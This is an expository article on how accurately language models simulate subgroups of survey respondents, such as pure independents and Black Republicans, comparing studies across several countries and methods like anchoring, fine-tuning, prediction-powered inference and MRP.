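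A simulation can make a group's members too similar to one another and too different from another group on the same question, as Sun and colleagues' simulation did with independents and Democrats on gun rules. In that simulation, 6.5 percent of independents wanted it to be harder to buy a gun, compared with 79 percent of Democrats, a gap of about 72 points. Among real independents the figure was 47 percent, so the real gap could not have exceeded 53 points even if every Democrat had wanted stricter rules.

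## Why do small groups and rare combinations of traits fare worse?

A group can be small but nearly unanimous, like the Black voters in the 2012 ANES, or large but divided, like independents when leaners are included. Pure independents are both few and divided, so their poor results cannot show whether size or division is the cause.

A group's size should affect a simulation only indirectly, if at all, because a researcher can ask a model for a thousand members of any group. Sampling error in a small group's survey data can make a simulation look less accurate than it is. Describing a rare group usually takes several traits, which the model may fail to combine. The model's training text may also contain little by or about the group.

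### Black Republicans

The draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) argues that models do substantially worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. It compares simulated answers to 30 policy questions with real people's answers in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. These are its results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column is apparently the share of questions on which the simulated and real majorities took the same side.

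| Group | Real respondents | Average error | Right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 points | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

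GPT-3.5's average error for Black Republicans was large, but slightly smaller than its error for White Republicans, a group 34 times the size. The model was wrong about Republicans in general. Republicans also had the largest typical error of the three party groups for every other model in the comparison except GPT-5 mini.

The last column fits the argument about rare groups better, since the simulation matched the majority among Black Republicans only half the time. That could also happen if Black Republicans are more evenly divided on these policies than White Republicans, because the same error flips a narrow majority more easily than a wide one.

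### What a model does with two traits

The largest test of combined traits is Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They used 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, and eight models ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt described a group by one, two or three traits (age, gender, race, income, party, religion or education) and asked the model to distribute 1,000 such people over the answer options. The researchers compared the resulting 21 million simulated distributions with the answers of every real group with at least 20 members.

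They began by checking how traits combine in real people. Call the difference between a group's answers and the whole population's answers the group's tilt. If tilts simply add up, then

tilt of people with traits A and B = tilt of A + tilt of B

Suppose 50 percent of the population favors a policy, along with 60 percent of women and 45 percent of people over 65. Adding each group's difference from the population average gives an estimate of 50 + 10 − 5 = 55 percent for women over 65. Real groups came close to this pattern. The researchers estimated how much of each trait's difference carried over to the combined group, and the median was 0.95 for both traits, where 1 would be exact addition.

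For the models, they looked at errors instead of tilts. A model makes a characteristic error for each trait, such as too many "favor" answers whenever the prompt mentions trait A. If it uses both traits, its error for the pair should resemble the two single errors added together. If it uses only one, its error should resemble that trait's error alone. The researchers measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors point in exactly the same direction, whatever their size. Here is an invented case:

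| Prompt | Favor | Neither | Oppose | Similarity to the error for both traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A only | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Trait B only | 0 | −10 | +10 | 0.64 |
| The two errors added | +10 | −20 | +10 | 0.94 |
| Both traits | +9 | −11 | +2 | n/a |

The error for trait A alone is the best match, so the test counts the model as having dropped trait B. Across all groups and questions, the error for a single trait was a better match than the sum in 75 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model. The figures were 79 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, both tested on only two waves.

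These percentages need a reference point, because the single traits get two chances to win and the margins are often tiny. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial data from GPT-4o-mini's real errors and its variation between repeated runs. When they made the errors add up exactly, a single trait still won 40.3 percent of the time. When they made one trait decide everything, it won 84.3 percent. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4, so it lay

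(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

of the way from using both traits to using one. Asking the model to integrate both traits, or to reason step by step, did not help.

A third trait added almost nothing. The sum of the errors for all three traits was the best match in only 8 to 10 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for artificial data in which all three traits mattered.

### Which trait gets dropped

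The models kept the trait with the larger real tilt in only 53 to 58 percent of cases, a few points more than chance. They kept race 9.5 points less often than its real influence warranted and religion 5 points less often, although these two traits had the largest real tilts on average. They kept gender, which had a small real tilt, 12.5 points too often.

Minority identities accounted for most of the loss. GPT-4o-mini kept "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" about 19 to 22 points less often than it should have, and "White" 16 points more often. A simulated Black Republican is therefore likely to answer much like any other simulated Republican.

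Assistant training does not seem to be the cause, at least in two open models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B already kept race 10.8 points less often than it should have, and assistant training changed this gap by less than a point. The result for Mistral 7B was similar. This comparison was not possible for the closed models because their base versions are not public.

Most of the error for a combination of traits comes from mistakes about the separate traits, and less of it comes from the model dropping one of them. GPT-4o-mini's average error for two-trait groups, measured by total variation distance, was 0.238. Adding up the model's own single-trait predictions made the error slightly worse, at 0.247, while adding up real single-trait survey results cut it to 0.062. Some of that improvement is circular, because Black Republicans, for example, are counted in the survey results for both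 Black respondents and Republicans. But when the single-trait results came from one half of the respondents and the combined estimates were checked against the other half, the error was still only 0.106, less than the typical difference between two random halves of the same group. GPT-3.5's results for Black Republicans fit this pattern, since its error for all Republicans was already large.

### Are rare combinations really harder?

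Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how unusual a combination of traits is by comparing how often it occurs with how often it would occur if the traits were unrelated. The most unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans, occur about a seventh as often as they would if their traits were unrelated. These combinations had the highest raw error, but after the researchers subtracted the sampling error expected for each group's size, their error was no higher than that of common combinations.

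Subtracting the expected sampling error from the raw error understates the models' error, as the researchers acknowledge. For Republican atheists, the raw error was 0.277 and the expected sampling error was 0.099, which leaves 0.178. Subtracting the squared errors and taking the square root gives about 0.26.

In a check that needs no correction, rarity was almost unrelated to error (a correlation of 0.04), but the check included only groups with at least 100 respondents. The researchers estimate that a single wave of such a panel contains only about thirty Black Republicans, so the check leaves out many of the groups at issue. There is good evidence that unusual combinations with a fair number of members are no harder to simulate than typical ones, but the surveys are too small to show whether this is true of the rarest combinations.

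### The order of the traits

A persona with several traits has to list them in some order, and that order may affect the model's answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for increasing border patrols differed by 6 points between the lowest and highest runs, and support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life differed by 20 points.

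These ranges are the gaps between the highest and lowest of 100 runs, so they overstate how much one change of order would typically shift the result. The standard deviation between runs was between 1.3 and 4 points, depending on the question. Some of that variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which researchers could measure by repeating runs with a fixed order. A 4-point standard deviation is still a problem for someone comparing two prompts, because one may score better by chance.

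The order in which traits are listed does not explain why models drop some of them. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos reversed the list, Gemma 2 9B kept the same trait in 76 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 88 percent, and neither model consistently favored the trait listed first.

### Is there too little text?

Many researchers suspect that models simulate some groups badly because the training text contains little by or about them. This is plausible for pure independents, because they tend to care less about politics, and the people who post about it are usually more interested and more polarized.

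A group's share of the training text can differ greatly from its share of the population. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models represent health attitudes more accurately for internet users, for people with more education and higher incomes, and for countries where more people are online. Ratto's results for the United States and Canada follow the same pattern. Most American adults have no college degree, so small size cannot explain the lower accuracy for that group. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training text, though, because people with little education or internet access also live and think differently from others.

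Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no sign that models drop traits from combinations because they have memorised published survey tables. Survey organisations often publish results by race and by party but rarely for both together, so a model that had memorised the tables might repeat the closest one and appear to drop a trait. If this were the cause, models should drop traits most often where their single-trait answers are most accurate. But GPT-4o-mini dropped traits in 78 to 79 percent of cases whether its single-trait answers were accurate or not.

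### Germany

Germany provides a different test because it has more parties and less text for a model to learn from. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 German-language personas based on 1,905 people who took part in the German Longitudinal Election Study after the 2017 election. The personas included party identification, left-right position, and views on immigration and inequality. GPT-3.5's answers matched 46 percent of the reported votes. It overpredicted Green voters, Left voters and non-voters, and underpredicted voters for the liberal FDP, the far-right AfD and small parties.

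In Germany, most people who identified with a party voted for it, but only half of those who voted for the FDP, the AfD or a small party identified with the party they chose. GPT-3.5 relied on party identification and did badly without it, so its trouble with voters who don't identify with a party extends beyond the United States.

Von der Heyde and colleagues note that less than 5 percent of text on the internet is in German, compared with more than half in English, and suggest that models learned mostly about typical, well-documented voters. They did not test this explanation. Their results have at least two other possible causes. A choice among six main parties is harder to predict than a choice between two candidates, and the personas of non-partisans lacked the trait that the model uses most. The personas also contained more information than GPT-3.5 extracted. A regression on the same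 respondents predicted votes better for every party, though unlike GPT-3.5 it was fitted to their answers.

*Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) also found that GPT-3.5 simulated American votes better than German ones, and attributed the difference to coalitions and tactical voting. The simulations were least accurate for young people. This weakens the explanation that models do worse on groups with little training text, because young people are well represented online. Their weaker attachment to parties could explain the result instead.

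### Taiwan

Ku, Liu and colleagues (*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, 2026) used a survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 election. They gave three open models each person's answers to 28 questions, some basic traits and the population's distribution of answers, and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got 52.1 percent right, OpenAI's gpt-oss 51.3 percent and Google's Gemma 3 47.6 percent. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6 percent, and a random forest trained on other respondents scored 58.3 percent.

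Ku and colleagues think Qwen did best because it trained on more Chinese text. That may be right, but Qwen beat gpt-oss by less than a point, and the three models differ in many other ways.

The models did worst on where people place themselves between independence and unification with China, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged 23.3 percent, compared with 56.1 percent for the random forest. A method could almost certainly reach 56 percent on an eleven-point scale only if many people had chosen the same point. The prompts included the population's distribution, so a shortage of text about Taiwanese opinion cannot easily explain why the models missed this clustering. The study has no separate results for voters without a party, so it cannot show whether the models reproduce them as poorly in Taiwan as in the United States and Germany.

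### Chile

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) simulated 1,482 Chilean survey respondents and tested whether GPT-4o-mini was less accurate for some groups across 16 questions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women or between urban and rural areas. Among age groups, only people aged 45 to 59 stood out, scoring about 3 points higher than the youngest group. If a shortage of training text were the main problem, accuracy would probably have been lower for rural Chileans.

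However, some of the questions could hardly have revealed a difference between groups. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.940 and a precision (the share of predictions that were right, averaged over the answers) of 0.883. If a simulation gives everyone the most common answer, and a share p of real people gave that answer, its accuracy is p and its precision is p². Since 0.940² is 0.884, the model seems to have given virtually every simulated Chilean the same answer. The figures for trust in Congress, 0.893 and 0.797, fit the same pattern. On such questions, a group's score depends only on the share of its real members who gave the most common answer. González-Bustamante and colleagues also did not compare people by education or income, the traits for which other studies found the clearest gaps.

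## What makes simulated subgroups more accurate?

Bang and colleagues found that a language model estimates subgroups several times more accurately when the prompt includes the poll's real result for the whole population. They express this gain as a number of respondents, so a researcher can weigh it against the cost of interviewing more people.

### Worth in respondents

As explained earlier, a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V is larger the more evenly a group is split. Let G be the model's squared error, summed over the options and averaged over many questions, after subtracting the poll's own sampling noise. The model is worth r respondents if G equals the error of r random people, V/r, which gives

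r = V / G

On a yes/no question that splits a group evenly, V is 0.50. A model that is typically off by 10 points has a squared error of 0.01 on each option, so G is 0.02 and the model is as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents. Halving its error to 5 points would make it as accurate as a sample of 100.

Worth adds up when a researcher combines a model with interviews. Suppose a researcher interviews n members of a group and averages their answers with the model's prediction, counting the prediction as r extra people. The interviews and the model make independent errors, so the expected squared error of the average is

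(n² · V/n + r² · V/r) / (n + r)² = V / (n + r)

The combination is therefore worth n + r respondents. The researcher doesn't need to know r exactly, because counting the model as any number of people up to 2r still gives a more accurate estimate than ignoring it.

Bang and colleagues applied this measure to 246 questions and the twenty subgroups of their weekly US poll. The poll ran in October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 performed best.

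| Estimate for each group | Worth in group respondents | Equivalent error on an evenly split yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| The real overall result, used for every group | 15 | 12.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, unaided | 27 | 9.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, anchored on the overall result | 116 | 4.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with the overall result in the prompt | 163 | 3.9 points |

The ranking is different for broad groups. Men and women answer much like the population as a whole, so for such groups the overall result alone was worth 179 respondents, and the best unaided model was worth 34. Weaker models also improved when given the overall result. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna went from being worth 6 group respondents to 36.

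### Anchoring on the overall result

Most of the gain comes from simple arithmetic. The researcher asks the model for two estimates, one for the group and one for everyone, and adds the difference between them to the real overall result:

anchored estimate = real overall result + (model's estimate for the group − model's estimate for everyone)

Suppose 60 percent of the population really favors a policy, and 53 percent of independents do. The model estimates 50 percent for everyone and 44 percent for independents, so it is 9 points too low for independents. The anchored estimate is 60 + (44 − 50) = 54 percent, which is 1 point too high.

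Anchoring works because the model tends to make the same error twice. If e is its error for the group and e′ its error for everyone, the anchored estimate's error is e − e′, and whatever the two have in common cancels. If both errors are typically the same size and have a correlation of ρ, the anchored squared error is 2(1 − ρ)G, so anchoring multiplies the model's worth by

1 / (2(1 − ρ))

Anchoring multiplies worth by 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8, makes no difference at 0.5, and lowers worth below that. In the weekly poll, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.89, and anchoring multiplied worth by 1.9 to 4.9. Claude Fable 5.2 improved further, from 116 to 163, when the prompt included the overall result, so it made some use of that figure beyond this arithmetic.

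Anchoring cannot fix subgroup errors that cancel out in the total. In the earlier invented electorate where simulated partisans were too loyal, the simulated total was correct, so anchoring would leave the errors of −7, +9 and −4 points unchanged.

Bang and colleagues repeated the test on 113 questions from several pollsters that published results for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The overall result alone was as accurate as a sample of 11 respondents from the group. Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 35 unaided, 99 when anchored and 128 when given the overall result (95 percent interval 94 to 187). These figures pool the three party groups, so none describes independents alone. Independents as a group usually fall between the two parties, so the overall result is probably a better guess for them than for partisans, which would leave the model less to add. The published category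 probably also includes leaners.

The method needs a capable model. With the overall result in the prompt, the three smallest open models were worth 3 to 9 respondents, which is less than the overall result was worth on its own. The method also works better when the researcher requests the group and population estimates together. When Bang and colleagues asked for them separately, the anchored worth of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 99 to 65 respondents, because the errors in the two estimates were less similar.

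### Why adding models barely helps

Averaging several models helps very little because they share errors. If two equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the number of respondents they are worth by 2/(1 + ρ), a gain of only 11 percent when ρ is 0.8. On the weekly poll's whole-population results, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31.2 respondents, and adding twelve other models raised this to 32.7. Showing Claude Fable 5.2 the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised it to 38.5.

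The subgroup results held up when Bang and colleagues settled their procedure in advance and ran it once on two later reports from the same poll. When given the overall result, the eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models were worth 3.7 to 9.8 times as much for subgroups as they were unaided. But the main subgroup test covers only one pollster in the weeks around one US election. Worth is also an average, and on older surveys a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Worth doesn't measure whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

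The method also requires a real poll on the same question, which already includes some members of each group. The weekly poll interviews about 170 Black respondents, while Claude Fable 5.2, when given the overall result, was as accurate as a sample of 103. The model can therefore add to the group's own sample but not replace it. Together they are worth at most 273 respondents, because the overall result given to the model already included the poll's Black respondents.

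### Interviews and long questionnaires

Another remedy is to give the model much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. In the revised results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered survey questions as each person, without seeing that person's answers to those questions.

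Simulations given only demographic traits, including political ones, matched 60.4 percent of participants' answers, about as many as always choosing the sample's most common answer (59.3 percent). The match rate was 69.4 percent with interviews, 69.3 percent with answers to other survey questions, and 72.8 percent with both. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

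Park and colleagues also measured how far accuracy differed between the best-simulated and worst-simulated group, in percentage points:

| Groups defined by | Demographic traits only | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column shows that some groups are harder for anyone to predict. If one ideological group repeats its own answers 5.2 points less often than another, a gap of that size in the simulation need not come from the model. By this measure, the combined record removed the part of the ideological gap that the model had added. But it also increased the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews without survey answers widened the gap by race.

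These gaps concern individual answers. The simulated groups also remained too distinct, as measured by the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology. This correlation was 0.57 in simulations using only demographic traits and 0.38 in those using the full record, compared with 0.26 among the participants.

A larger test of digital twins was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic choices and demographic traits. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and luxury goods, and compared 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a share of the answer scale, so a perfect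 score is 1.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using the full record was not significantly more accurate than using demographic traits, although it ranked people somewhat better. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried several other models and settings, with little improvement.

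The two studies differ in how closely the record related to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes partly from other attitudes in the same survey. Peng and colleagues used a record mostly about personality and thinking skills, and their new studies covered unrelated subjects. A record of someone's political opinions would therefore probably improve a simulated vote more than a personality test would. The studies also used different models and scores, so this explanation is uncertain.

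Peng and colleagues found that twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. GPT-3, by contrast, matched moderates and pure independents poorly, but on a different task, in which it had to choose between two candidates. On a scale, a model that keeps to the middle is never far from a person who also answers near the middle, so the low spread in the twins' answers could make moderates look well simulated.

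### Invented personas

Interviews are expensive, so some researchers have a model write a life story for each simulated person or use ready-made synthetic personas. The available tests suggest that detail helps only if it is true of the person and relevant to the question. Park and colleagues found that even short self-descriptions written by the real participants did no better than demographic traits, scoring 59.7 percent.

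*Necessary for What?* gave eleven open models personas from a synthetic collection that matches US census distributions. Personas with four traits slightly improved estimates for the population and for subgroups. When the same personas had nine traits, including exact age, occupation and city, the errors were larger than with no persona. The test used lists of traits rather than full life stories, so it is only indirect evidence about life stories.

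### Does the model need to know who is in the group?

A researcher who holds survey records can sort simulated answers into groups without telling the model which group a person belongs to. *Necessary for What?* tested whether this is enough to reproduce real differences between groups. Each prompt contained eight of a person's earlier answers. Some prompts also included the person's 15 demographic traits, and others included the traits of another respondent chosen at random. The analysis covered 1,281 statistically significant differences of at least 5 points between groups of real respondents in a Pew survey on economic inequality. A simulation counted as reproducing a difference if its answers also showed a significant difference of at least 5 points in the same direction.

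| Traits in the prompt | Real group differences reproduced by the median model |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| The person's own | 41.8% |
| Another person's | 11.6% |

To compare groups accurately, the model therefore needs each respondent's own traits. Removing a trait mostly harmed comparisons between the groups it defines. When the profile left out religion, for example, the share of differences between religious groups that the median model reproduced fell from 23 to 13 percent.

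The traits reduced the median model's error on a subgroup's own percentages by only 0.4 points, and random profiles from census records did about as well. Without any traits, the models' distributions for the whole sample were 22 to 51 points from the real ones, so errors common to all groups were much larger than the differences between groups.

A model given the trait may rely on it too heavily. People with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the profiles were swapped, the median model's answers differed by 51 points between the two incomes named in the prompts, but by only 2 points between people who really had those incomes. The model relied on the income label and used almost no information about wealth from the eight answers.

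Party was not among the 15 traits. The results suggest that researchers who want to compare pure independents with partisans should include party and the direction of any lean in the prompt, although the party label may then lead the model to produce a stereotype.

### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also train the model further on real survey data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the share of each of 22 subgroups that chose each answer. They trained the models to minimise the KL divergence from each group's real answer distribution to the predicted one.

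The researchers tested the models on Pew questions about subjects outside the training data and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. These are the Wasserstein distances for Meta's Llama 3 70B, averaged over the subgroups:

| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
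| Llama 3 70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed about 41 percent of the accuracy gap between the best prompt and a real sample on the Pew questions, and 50 percent on the General Social Survey. Suh and colleagues report that the gains were similar across group sizes and extended to groups outside the training data. A researcher could therefore train a model on well-measured groups and apply it to a small one.

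But the gains may not extend to every kind of question or measure. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the same data with models given only a demographic description. The trained models' average error, as a share of the true average answer, was 45 percent on a question about living standards and 33 percent on one about the Supreme Court, compared with 48 and 31 percent for the untrained models. On daily calorie intake, which is far from opinion polling, the trained models did much worse, with an error of 181 percent compared with 88.

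Training also works better if the model has useful information about each person. Park and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the questions it would later predict. The trained model matched 75.2 percent of answers when it had each person's interview and survey record, but 62.2 percent when it had only demographic traits.

Another option is to train a model on how answers shift from one group to another. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes one such method, Distribution Shift Alignment, that needed 53 to 69 percent less real data.

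### Correcting with a small human sample

None of these remedies guarantees that the estimate for a new question is right. Prediction-powered inference does so, within a margin of error, by interviewing a few real people and measuring how wrong the simulation is for them. Krsteski and colleagues write the corrected estimate as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ)

The first sum covers N simulated people whose real answers are unknown. The second covers n people who answered the survey, where yⱼ is person j's real answer and ŷⱼ is the simulated one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model, and at λ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary survey average.

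In an invented example, a researcher simulates 2,000 pure independents, and 58 percent favor a policy. The researcher also interviews 100 real pure independents and simulates each of them.

| | Simulated favor | Simulated oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real favor | 34 | 12 | 46 |
| Real oppose | 26 | 28 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simulation is 14 points too high for the people the researcher interviewed. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 0.58 + (0.46 − 0.60) = 0.44. This removes the bias but adds noise, because the simulated answer differs from the real one for 38 of the 100 people. The standard error is 6.1 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 interviews alone, so the researcher would have had a more precise estimate without the model.

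The best λ here is about 0.25. It gives an estimate of 0.25 × 0.58 + (0.46 − 0.25 × 0.60) = 0.455 and a standard error of 4.8 points, equivalent to 107 interviews, so the simulation adds as much information as seven more interviews would.

The agreement in this table is 0.62 and Cohen's kappa is 0.25, the same as GPT-3's scores for pure independents in 2016. If the simulated sample is very large, the best λ multiplies the effective number of interviews by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The table's c of 0.26 gives a gain of 7 percent. With c at 0.93, about the kappa that GPT-3 reached for strong partisans in 2012, 100 interviews would give the same precision as more than 700 without the correction. The correction therefore adds the least precision for the groups whose members are hardest to predict.

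The published results are similar to this example. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers for each question about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The simulations' average errors were between 35 and 86 percent without correction and between 3 and 5 percent with the best λ. But 100 interviews alone also have no systematic bias, and adding the simulations made them only as informative as 101 to 107 interviews on average. The highest gain for a single survey was 14 percent. With λ fixed at 1, the interviews lost about a third or more of their value. The researchers also found that a fixed number of human answers helps more in the correction than in training the model.

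With pooling, as Bang and colleagues do it, interviews with 100 group members and a model worth 163 respondents would together be worth 263 respondents, compared with 107 under prediction-powered inference. Pooling yields more because it assumes the model's error on a new question will be similar to its typical error on earlier ones. Prediction-powered inference measures the error separately on each question, and measuring the model's bias from 100 people takes almost as much information as measuring the group's opinion from them.

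Judging a model by earlier questions is risky. When Bang and colleagues used other surveys to estimate how much a model's answers were worth, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the true figure. Combining the model's answers with interviews was still more accurate than using interviews alone in all 128 of their tests, but those tests covered whole populations, not subgroups.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

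Survey researchers had a standard method for small groups long before language models. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, starts with a real poll and a statistical model that predicts each answer from traits such as age, race, education and state. The regression estimates the answer for every combination of traits, including those with few or no respondents. It draws the estimates for thinly covered categories toward the pattern in the rest of the data, and leaves well-covered ones closer to their own respondents' answers. The researcher then averages the estimates for the combinations that make up the group, weighting each by its share of the group in the census:

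group estimate = Σ (people in combination × predicted share) / Σ (people in combination)

This is the same weighted average as the formula for silicon sampling, except that MRP learns its predictions from real answers to the question.

The regression pulls a group's estimate toward the rest of the data, much as pooling does. Suppose 25 members of a group answer a poll and 60 percent say yes, while the regression predicts 50 percent from everyone else's answers. If that prediction is as reliable as the answers of 15 respondents, the combined estimate is (25 × 60 + 15 × 50) / 40, or 56 percent.

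Bang and colleagues compared language models with simpler relatives of MRP. A hierarchical model that pooled information across groups, without a language model, was as accurate as surveying 16 members of the group, hardly better than using the overall result. When they added answers from 25 real members of each group, the best estimate without a language model was as accurate as surveying 46. Starting instead from Claude Fable 5.2 with the overall result raised this to 186. They did not test MRP itself because it needs each respondent's answers, which the pollster had not published.

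Regressions that do use individual answers perform much better. In *Necessary for What?*, a regression trained on other panel members' answers to the same question reproduced 82 percent of the group differences, about twice as many as the median language model. Both methods had the same traits and earlier answers for each person. In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees trained in a similar way matched 72.6 percent of individual answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey records. A researcher who already has individual answers to the question should start with a regression and use a language model for questions that nobody has asked yet.

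MRP is especially hard to apply to pure independents because the census does not record party. The researcher first has to estimate how many people in each combination of traits lean to neither party, and survey estimates of the total range from 7 to about 20 percent. The regression also produces estimates close to the average if demographic traits do little to predict how these people differ from one another.

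### Which remedies need real members of the group?

The remedies differ in how much a researcher has to know about the group beforehand.

| Remedy | Data from real members of the group | Other real data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result in the prompt, or anchoring | None | A poll of the whole population on the same question |
| More models | None | None |
| Invented personas | None | Census distributions |
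| Interviews or long questionnaires | A detailed record of each person, but no answer to the new question | None |
| Training on survey answers | Past answers from the group, though gains also extend to other groups | Thousands of past questions |
| Prediction-powered inference | Answers to the new question | Traits of many more members |
| MRP | Answers to the new question, but only a few | The rest of the poll and census counts |

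Anchoring is the cheapest effective remedy for a group that is hard to reach, but it depends on the model correctly estimating the gap between the group and the population. Checking that estimate requires responses from members of the group. Since a typical poll contains too few pure independents to check any one question precisely, researchers should average the gaps over many questions.
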